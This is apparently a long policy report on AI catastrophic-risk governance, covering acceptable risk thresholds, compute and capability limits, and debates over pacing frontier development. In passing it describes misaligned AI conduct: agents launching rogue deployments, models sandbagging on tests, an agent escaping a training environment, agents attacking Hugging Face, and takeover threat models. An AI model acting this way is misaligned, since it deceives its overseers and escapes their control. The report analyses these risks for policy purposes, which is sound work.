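The danger depends on how many ministries do this, whether they keep staff who could do the job themselves, and where the state gets its money. None of these is a property of the model, so testing the model would not help much. Testing groups of agents would not help much either, since the agents might cooperate perfectly and the danger would remain.

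Current safety assessments mostly cover risks other than gradual loss of control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. The report did not assess whether human control could weaken slowly through uses that people have authorised, so its result is not evidence for or against that risk. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a similar gap.

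People can also review every action and still miss where the actions lead. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* gives the example of a user who approves 47 steps in a row this way. A country could do the same with thousands of sensible uses of AI.

A better test would examine institutions. Statisticians could track how much of a state's revenue depends on people's work, or how often officials overrule an AI's recommendation. A city could switch off its AI systems for a day to check whether staff can still run the water supply. Some of this work needs data that only AI companies hold. In spring 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of how people use Claude. The company acknowledges that outsiders must otherwise rely on either AI companies' own analyses or public datasets that overrepresent casual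 use.

### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have, preventing AI from gaining too much, and strengthening people's influence. To do this well, researchers would need to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them and find the points beyond which people can't recover their influence, but there is no accepted way to do either.

The most familiar remedy is to require a person to oversee important decisions. The Social Science Research Council used fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to identify four conditions for effective oversight of agents: people must understand the system, see what it does, be able to control it and step in early enough. These conditions are demanding even in one laboratory. If a ministry's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and each takes a minute to review, reviewing them all would take about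 21 full-time officials. A ministry could afford that, but a company whose competitors skip such reviews would be tempted to skip them too.

Other remedies are economic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work has to happen in society, by managing how AI is introduced and making sure people can meet their needs. A basic income would prevent hunger but not restore people's leverage, because whoever pays it can also reduce it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and in 2016 the governor cut it by about half. Shares in AI companies that each citizen owns outright would be harder to take away, though a state that no longer feared its citizens could change the law to take them.

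Developers could also train AI to protect people's independence. Sharma and colleagues found that even a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score, so developers would need a better training signal than people's immediate approval. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests, which might help citizens monitor a government too complex to follow unaided, but nobody has tried this across a whole country.

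All these measures limit something that companies and governments want to do, and they fail if enough competitors refuse to adopt them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the gradual loss of control. Mowshowitz thinks stopping it would take unprecedented coordination, and rules far more restrictive than those needed to keep such AI from being developed.

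## How much risk is acceptable

Any rule short of a complete ban on advanced AI allows some chance of disaster, even if nobody says how much. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants state the risk they accept as a number. There is no agreed figure for AI, and people disagree about who should choose one and whether anyone could tell if a developer had exceeded it.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

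Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one event in 114,155 years of continuous flight. The limit applies to each kind of failure separately, so a plane that could fail in a hundred such ways might have a total failure rate of one in ten million hours.

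*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators have to keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. A separate rule limits a member of the public's radiation dose from normal operation to 1 millisievert a year. Radiation experts usually assume about a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, so a dose at the limit carries a risk of about 1 in 20,000.

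These nuclear limits protect individuals. For accidents that kill many people at once, regulators often tolerate a lower chance as the number of deaths rises. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) shows that such limits differ widely for an accident with 1,000 deaths. A British guideline allows a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 people. If the chance falls in proportion to the rise in deaths, the limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in 100,000 a year. A Dutch guideline lowers the chance a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, so its limit for 1,000 deaths is far stricter.

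| Limit | What the figure covers | Highest chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| American airliners | One kind of catastrophic failure, in a plane that flies 3,000 hours a year | 1 in 330,000 |
| British nuclear plants, upper limit | Death of an individual | 1 in 10,000 |
| British nuclear plants, lower limit | Death of an individual | 1 in 1 million |
| Radiation dose limit | Fatal cancer in someone who receives the full dose | 1 in 20,000 |
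| British curve | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in 100,000 |
| Dutch curve | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in 1 billion |

Extending the British curve to eight billion deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year, which nobody could verify. Extinction would also kill every individual, so the limit on individual risk is relevant too. By the nuclear standard, a yearly chance of extinction above 1 in 10,000 would be unacceptable even to someone who gave no special weight to the end of humanity.

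### Why AI is harder to measure

Engineers calculate an aircraft's risk from its parts rather than testing it for a billion hours. If a plane has three independent hydraulic systems and each fails once in 1,000 flight hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can then compare the results with the records of millions of real flights.

A neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates, and its copies tend to fail together. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, adds that there is little historical data, that AI may fail in new ways, and that much depends on how people and institutions respond. Unlike a mechanical part, an AI might also behave differently when it is being tested.

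### Turning a limit into something developers can test

A risk threshold is a stated limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be. Koessler and colleagues described two ways to use one. A developer can estimate a system's risk and compare it directly with the limit, or use the limit to work out which abilities would be too dangerous without certain safeguards and then test for those abilities. In 2024 they recommended relying mainly on the second method, because risk estimates were too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision.

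Campos and colleagues worked out the second method in more detail. They start with a risk tolerance, such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Experts then choose measurable signs of danger, such as success on a set of hacking tasks, and measurable signs of control, such as the share of attacks that the safeguards stop. Any two of the risk tolerance, the level of danger and the level of control determine the third.

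Suppose experts estimate that, without safeguards, a model that passes a certain hacking test would have a 20% chance per year of causing such damage. To stay within the 10% tolerance, the safeguards must remove half of the risk. If the next model would have an 80% chance, they must remove seven-eighths. Campos and colleagues say a developer that can't achieve this must pause development.

The method makes the reasoning visible, but the 20% is still an expert's estimate. If the true figure were 60%, safeguards that halved the risk would leave it at 30%, three times the tolerance, and the developer would still pass every test.

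Few companies have gone even this far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the framework promised to bring risk to an "acceptable" level without defining that level. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) still found that frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, and urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

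### Who should set the limit

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. Without such a process, each developer sets its own tolerance through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't tell what that tolerance is.

Experts broadly agree that companies should not decide alone. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These were the average scores:

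| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| AI companies should set them for now, and governments later | −1.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Panels that include companies, governments, academics, civil society and affected people should set them | 1.08 |
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds them | 1.56 |
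| Conflicts of interest can influence how they are set | 1.54 |

The specialists were much less sure how to choose a risk threshold. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis all got modest support, with scores between 0.59 and 0.63. On average, the specialists were exactly neutral about whether exceeding a threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because they did not trust the estimates.

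The survey shows little about what the public would accept. Schuett and colleagues also ran an online consultation open to anyone, but only 45 people took part, and at least three of them had also answered the expert survey. Participants called for both expert assessment and public involvement. Some specialists worried that most people lack the technical knowledge to contribute. Their concern is a reason to leave the risk estimates to experts, but nobody can work out from technical knowledge how much danger other people should have to live with.

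### Is a bad estimate better than none?

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examined five companies' safety frameworks from before April 2025. None stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards or described a process for estimating probabilities. The paper appeared in a series for the personal views of staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticised in 2012.

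Collman and colleagues mainly object that the companies list the dangers they can foresee and then treat the list as complete. They compare this to crossing a minefield while avoiding only the mines one can detect. For example, Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. A poorly understood danger should raise the estimate of total risk, but leaving it out has the same effect as setting its risk to zero.

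The Frontier Model Forum had already said that the industry avoids such numbers because producing reliable risk estimates is "a complex and imprecise task". It prefers thresholds based on a model's abilities, because developers can measure those more easily than they can estimate the model's effects on society. It accepts that risk thresholds would be a more direct basis for decisions if good estimation methods existed.

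Collman and colleagues reply that an imprecise estimate should come with a wide range. A company that puts a risk between 0.1% and 10% still tells the public something important, because even 0.1% is far above what nuclear regulators tolerate. Collman and colleagues suspect that companies avoid numbers because honest ones would alarm investors and politicians. That is hard to prove, but the specialists in the survey had a similar worry, giving an average rating of 1.44 to the statement that companies may play down risks to stay within limits.

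The industry's better argument against strict limits on estimated risk is that staff can manipulate the estimates. If a release depends on whether an estimate is 0.9% or 1.1%, and the true figure could be ten times higher or lower, they can adjust a few assumptions to get the answer they want. Publishing the range and its assumptions avoids much of this problem, because outsiders can then challenge them. Anthropic has since begun to do this for biological weapons, publishing estimates for each step towards an attack, but this doesn't commit it to a limit.

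### An economist's calculation

Limits from other industries leave out what people would gain from AI. The economist Charles I. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, weighs the gains against a one-time chance δ (delta) that everyone dies when AI is adopted. Society should adopt AI if:

> (1 − δ) × value with AI > value without AI

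The highest acceptable risk therefore depends on how much AI could improve people's lives. It equals 1 − (value without AI ÷ value with AI). If AI doubled the value of the future, the highest acceptable chance of extinction would be 50%. If AI raised that value by 5%, the limit would be about 4.8%.

Jones starts from American estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If death counts as 0, a year at today's income counts as 6. Jones then needs a value for γ (gamma), the number economists use to describe how quickly extra income loses its worth. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount, so more income can keep improving life almost without limit. When γ is 2, a doubling raises the value of a year from 6 to 6.5, ten times today's income raises it to 6.9, and no income can raise it above 7.

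Jones then adds up the value of all future years, with later years counting for less. When γ is 2, the total is 325 if incomes grow by 2% a year without AI, and 341.7 if they grow by 10% a year with it. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9%. If AI also halves death rates, so that people live to 200 on average instead of 100, the total rises to 458 and the highest acceptable risk to 29%.

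| How fast extra income loses worth | 10% growth | Infinite income at once | 10% growth and 200-year lives | Infinite income and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| Fastest (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Longer life matters so much because it is the same kind of good that extinction would destroy. Once people are fairly rich, more money can't compensate them for a high chance of death, but a lower chance of dying from cancer can. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds that very little extinction risk is acceptable when γ is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth.

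These limits are thousands of times higher than those in aviation or nuclear power. They apply to a single gamble with enormous gains, whereas a nuclear plant produces electricity that people could get in other ways. The limits also range from 1.9% to 95%, so the model can't settle how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues caution that cost-benefit analysis works badly when uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to quantify. It is more useful for showing what people disagree about. Someone who would accept a 20% risk probably expects AI to extend lives a great deal, and others can ask for evidence of that.

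The formula also compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, but Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better if safety research can reduce the risk. In the same calculation, with γ at 2, a five-year delay would be as bad as a 0.9% chance of extinction if AI brought only faster growth, and about a 3% chance if it also doubled lifespans. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than that, so anyone who thinks the present risk is 10% and that five years of research could halve it would have good reason to wait.

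### Who takes the risk and who gains

The calculation treats humanity as one person entitled to risk their own life, but a few companies and governments would be deciding for everyone else. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who studied public attitudes to work out how safe is safe enough. In 1969 Starr estimated that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. Extinction risk from AI would be imposed on most people, because nobody could opt out of it.

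If this objection means that everyone must agree, it is weak, since no power station has unanimous consent either. It is more convincing as a demand for a legitimate public decision and for a much lower limit on risk than people would choose for themselves.

Future generations can't take part in that decision. In Jones's model, if AI brings only wealth, giving their lives more weight lowers the acceptable risk, which approaches zero as the discount on the future does. But if AI also halves death rates, the result reverses and the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. Many people would take this as a reason to doubt the model. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse.

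The gains would also be unequal. In Jones's simpler model, in which the danger continues for as long as AI is in use, the highest yearly risk worth taking equals the growth rate divided by the value of a year of life. With γ at 2 and growth of 10%, it depends heavily on what a person already has:

| Yearly consumption | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest yearly risk worth taking |
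|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2.5 | 4% |
| $40,000 | 6 | 1.7% |
| $80,000 | 13 | 0.8% |

If everyone's income grew at the same rate, poorer people would have more to gain from growth and should be willing to accept more risk. But if most of the gains go to the owners of AI companies, someone whose income stays the same has no reason to accept any risk. Poorer people may also be the least likely to receive those gains unless governments redistribute them.

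### Small additions to a growing total

Companies often avoid the question of total risk by asking only about marginal risk, meaning the risk a new model adds. This can be sensible, because blocking a dangerous answer in one model achieves little if anyone can download another model that gives it.

How much risk a new model adds depends on what it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six companies' frameworks referred to risk relative to rivals' models. In its framework, OpenAI said it might reduce its safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model without comparable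 ones. It promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the rival.

European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe, so safety cannot decline. A developer that compares itself with its least careful rival can become less safe. Williams and colleagues say it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

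They also doubt that companies can judge a rival's abilities and safeguards well enough from outside. Even if companies could, the risk of accidents grows with the number of users, so a second careless model with 100 million users adds a lot of harm. People can also combine two models to do what neither could do alone.

The larger problem is that many small additions make a large total. Suppose ten developers may each cause a catastrophe with a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, the upper limit for a British nuclear plant. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does so within a decade is:

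> 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. With a hundred developers, the chance would be almost 10% a decade.

Adding up each developer's risk can overstate the total. The online essay *marginal risk is bs* points out that developers use similar technology, so if one system is dangerous, the others probably are too, and if one AI killed everyone, a second that would have done the same would add no further harm. If all ten developers always failed together, the total risk would be only 0.1% a decade. However, more developers also means more competition, which could lead each to take more risk than it would alone.

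Total risk can also climb if each new model is compared only with the latest one. Suppose ten developers each release four models a year, and each release adds one in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points, to the yearly risk. The 40 releases together add 0.4 points a year, so after five years the yearly risk is two points higher. A stricter limit on each release would not help much, because developers could reach the same level in smaller steps.

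The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that companies or regulators must first fix a tolerable level of risk, and only then measure added risk against it. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's risk reports are meant to cover the absolute risk from its models, even when those models add little to the risk from what rivals have released. This makes the total risk easier to see, but each company still reports only on itself.

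Keeping the combined risk from ten developers at 1 in 10,000 a year would limit each to about 1 in 100,000. If an eleventh developer entered the market, the other ten would have to become safer to keep the total from rising, and none of them has a reason to do that unless a regulator adds up the risk from all of them.

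## Limits on ability and on the pace of progress

A regulator who wanted to cap the combined risk from all developers would need something to measure, but nobody can directly measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe. Companies and lawmakers therefore rely on stand-ins, such as the computation used in training, scores on tests of dangerous abilities, or the time between successive models.

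### Training compute

The simplest stand-in for a model's ability is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Developers can calculate the figure before training begins, when there is no model yet to steal or misuse. Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. Sixteen H100s, a common AI chip in 2024, would need about 50 years to reach the European threshold if they ran at 40% of their top speed.

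The same amount of compute produces more ability every year, though. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train would take about 10²³ after four years, far below the threshold. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that laws with compute thresholds also assume that models improve through more pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. But developers were already getting gains by letting models reason for longer when they answer, which adds nothing to the training total.

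A compute threshold therefore works better for choosing which models need a closer look than for separating safe models from unsafe ones. European law mostly uses it that way. A company can argue that a model above the threshold is harmless, and the European Commission can add models below it.

### One capability threshold, step by step

Company safety frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds. For example, the threshold Anthropic considered when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was based on a threat model, a description of who might do harm and how. The threat was a person with basic scientific training who wants a biological weapon but lacks the expertise to make one.

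Anthropic based its test on that description and had people draft plans for acquiring such a weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had calculated that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the added risk acceptable, while 5 times would not. The result was just below the lower figure, but the company decided that it could not rule out the danger and acted as if the model had crossed the threshold. It therefore applied the required safeguards, which were classifiers to block help with such weapons and stronger protection against theft of the weights.

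Things can go wrong at every step. A good plan on paper does not prove that someone could build a weapon, small trials have wide margins of error, and a model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform. Safeguards can also fail after the decision is made. The classifiers that this threshold called for did not run on Anthropic's contractor platforms for the next eleven months.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". A model is "High" in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. "Critical" covers new kinds of danger and requires safeguards during development as well. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels and uses tests that should give warning before a model reaches one.

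### Which of these rules are binding

The companies wrote these frameworks and can change them. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but its 2026 policy makes some measures depend on what the rest of the industry does. SB 53 makes such promises slightly more binding by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show they meet the binding duties of the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused. Signatories must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must define tiers and decide in advance what to do when a model reaches one.

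| Rule | Where the line lies | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks | Dangerous abilities that each company defines | No, except through SB 53 |
| EU Code of Practice | Tiers that each company defines for four risks | No, but signing is a way to comply with the AI Act |
| EU AI Act | Extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Yes, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
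| SB 53 | Duties above 10²⁶ operations | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |

So the law obliges the largest developers to have a line but mostly leaves them to decide where it goes.

### Forbidden behaviours

A ban on certain behaviours avoids the need to measure ability. At a meeting in Beijing in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed several such red lines. For example, they said no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or carry out a seriously harmful cyberattack on its own.

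The main attraction of these rules is that almost everyone can agree to them. But people may discover a violation only after it has happened, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Even if a system breaks no rules in testing, that is weak evidence that it will break none in billions of later uses.

A ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, is also hard to word. Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to speed up calculations on their chips. At the other, an AI would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involved. A ban has to draw a line somewhere in between, and AI companies are constantly moving along the spectrum.

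### Limits relative to people

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes how the limits would work. Laboratories would agree on a series of thresholds, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

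OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist had made the case eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually come next, then:

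> perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the next three words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model's prediction is as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gives each word a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. In base 2, the loss falls from 2 bits a word to 1, so the better model could be used to compress the text into half the space.

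Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Perplexity is much less suitable for comparing AI's ability with people's. Redwood Research found in 2022 that people were worse at guessing the next word than even small language models, so by this measure AI surpassed people years ago without becoming superintelligent.

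Someone would have to work out which score corresponds to which dangerous ability, which is difficult. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain part of the reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Loss depends only on the probability a model gives to the right answer, but the model's score on a multiple-choice test also depends on how it spreads the remaining probability over the wrong answers, which is harder to forecast.

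Altman and Brockman did not put a number on the first limit, say who would check compliance, or specify a penalty for breaking it. They did say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The company also reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment.

### Kaplan's objections

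Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but said it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

It misses much of what makes models capable. Pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The scores below come from Lorica and from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026):

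| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |

A limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's own graph shows pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A cap just beyond GPT-4's score on that graph would also have allowed nearly all of that period's progress.

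In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov finds that capability rose about half as fast among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity as among the leading open models. If closed models behave the same way, a cap on pretraining could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do. Companies forbidden to improve pretraining would also put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

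Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the limit by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model built never to use the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to the first Z in the test text, making its perplexity infinite, so it would comply with any limit. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one.

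The last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misalignment. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents. This objection is probably the most serious of the three, because the cap could make each unit of progress more dangerous.

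Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity leaves out later training and had proposed using it with other measurements, so the two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Larsen and colleagues would support even the simple version, provided an independent body judged compliance. Their main worry is an overhang. Developers would keep discovering better training methods during the limit, and if someone broke or relaxed it, abilities could jump almost to the level they would have reached without it.

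### Pace as a condition of safety

Whether it is reckless to deploy a system can change from year to year, depending on whether safety work has caught up. If a developer needs six months to understand each new model but releases one every four months, it falls further behind with each release.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. First, AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its own successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents will do. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers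 can learn far more from today's models, and an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

This rests on a more general claim that Amodei makes in the November sequel. He says the danger depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see inside them and whether they hold back when something looks wrong, and is not a roll of "cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He concludes that AI can be built safely and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The objection is fair, because careful choices almost certainly lower the risk, but it doesn't follow that they can lower it far enough.

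Amodei proposes five principles for legislation:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block both releases and internal use.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.
- A new, significantly more capable model may not help to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, a period that an agency could extend.
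- The pace of the frontier itself is subject to limits, so that safety and security keep up with ability.

He wants these rules to let states go further and keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause. Federal legislation has largely stalled, but that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

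Anthropic has meanwhile slowed some of its work unilaterally. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

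### What a delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to work out how much time such measures gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's median estimates:

| Measure | What it postpones | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining one model | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
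| 14-day wait, kept up for every model | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, kept up for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait, kept up for every model | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues, so its staff can keep improving training methods and then apply them to the postponed model. These figures come from a model of AI progress with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. But even if it is off by a lot, the gain would still be much shorter than six weeks. The estimate also covers only when dangerous abilities arrive. Better protection of the weights could justify the delay even if those abilities arrived no later.

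By the same estimates, the waiting period Amodei wants the law to require would gain less than half a year, well short of the extra year or two he thinks would greatly reduce the risk. The rest would have to come from longer waits or the principle on pacing. Lifland wants a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, and doubts that blocking individual models would work as well.

The deeper disagreement is about how long it would take to learn how to align superintelligent AI. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States could not slow down for that long on its own without losing its lead, and would probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate a deal, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless.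 Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### A line below superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would keep a fixed limit on AI ability for as long as nobody knows how to align superintelligence. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing what the systems will want. Evolution trained humans to seek nutritious food, yet they invented sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, an AI trained to please people could end up wanting something that only resembled pleasing people during training. A superintelligence with such aims would have no reason to leave people the resources they need, and people could not stop it.

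Their conclusion also assumes that researchers can test their methods only on AI that is too weak to take over, and that the methods then have to work the first time on AI that is strong enough. Amodei is hopeful because he assumes instead that lessons from today's models will carry over to stronger ones. All the evidence so far comes from systems too weak to take over, so it cannot settle whether those lessons will carry over.

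MIRI researchers turned the idea into a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold, and monitor any group of chips with more combined computing power than sixteen H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the limit. Existing AI that is safe could stay in use.

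Verification is the obvious difficulty. Inspectors could probably track most advanced chips, since only a few factories make them. But better training methods would let developers get more from the same amount of computation, so the treaty also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence. That ban is much harder to verify, because a useful idea can fit on a whiteboard. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models could already become superhuman AI researchers with further training alone. If so, a limit on large new training runs would come too late unless it also covered further training. MIRI's draft does cover it, but the limit has to be low enough to keep models from reaching that level.

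Some object that a rival would cheat. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would kill the people of whichever country built it. No government that believed this would want to win the race, but a government that thinks it can control the technology will see a large prize, so the argument deters only governments that believe it.

A ban would also delay AI's benefits, including cures for many people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Jones calculates that a five-year delay is no worse than about a 3% chance of extinction. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone would therefore accept the delay, but it could be the greater harm if, as Amodei is confident, the risk can be made very small.

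### What each camp would refuse

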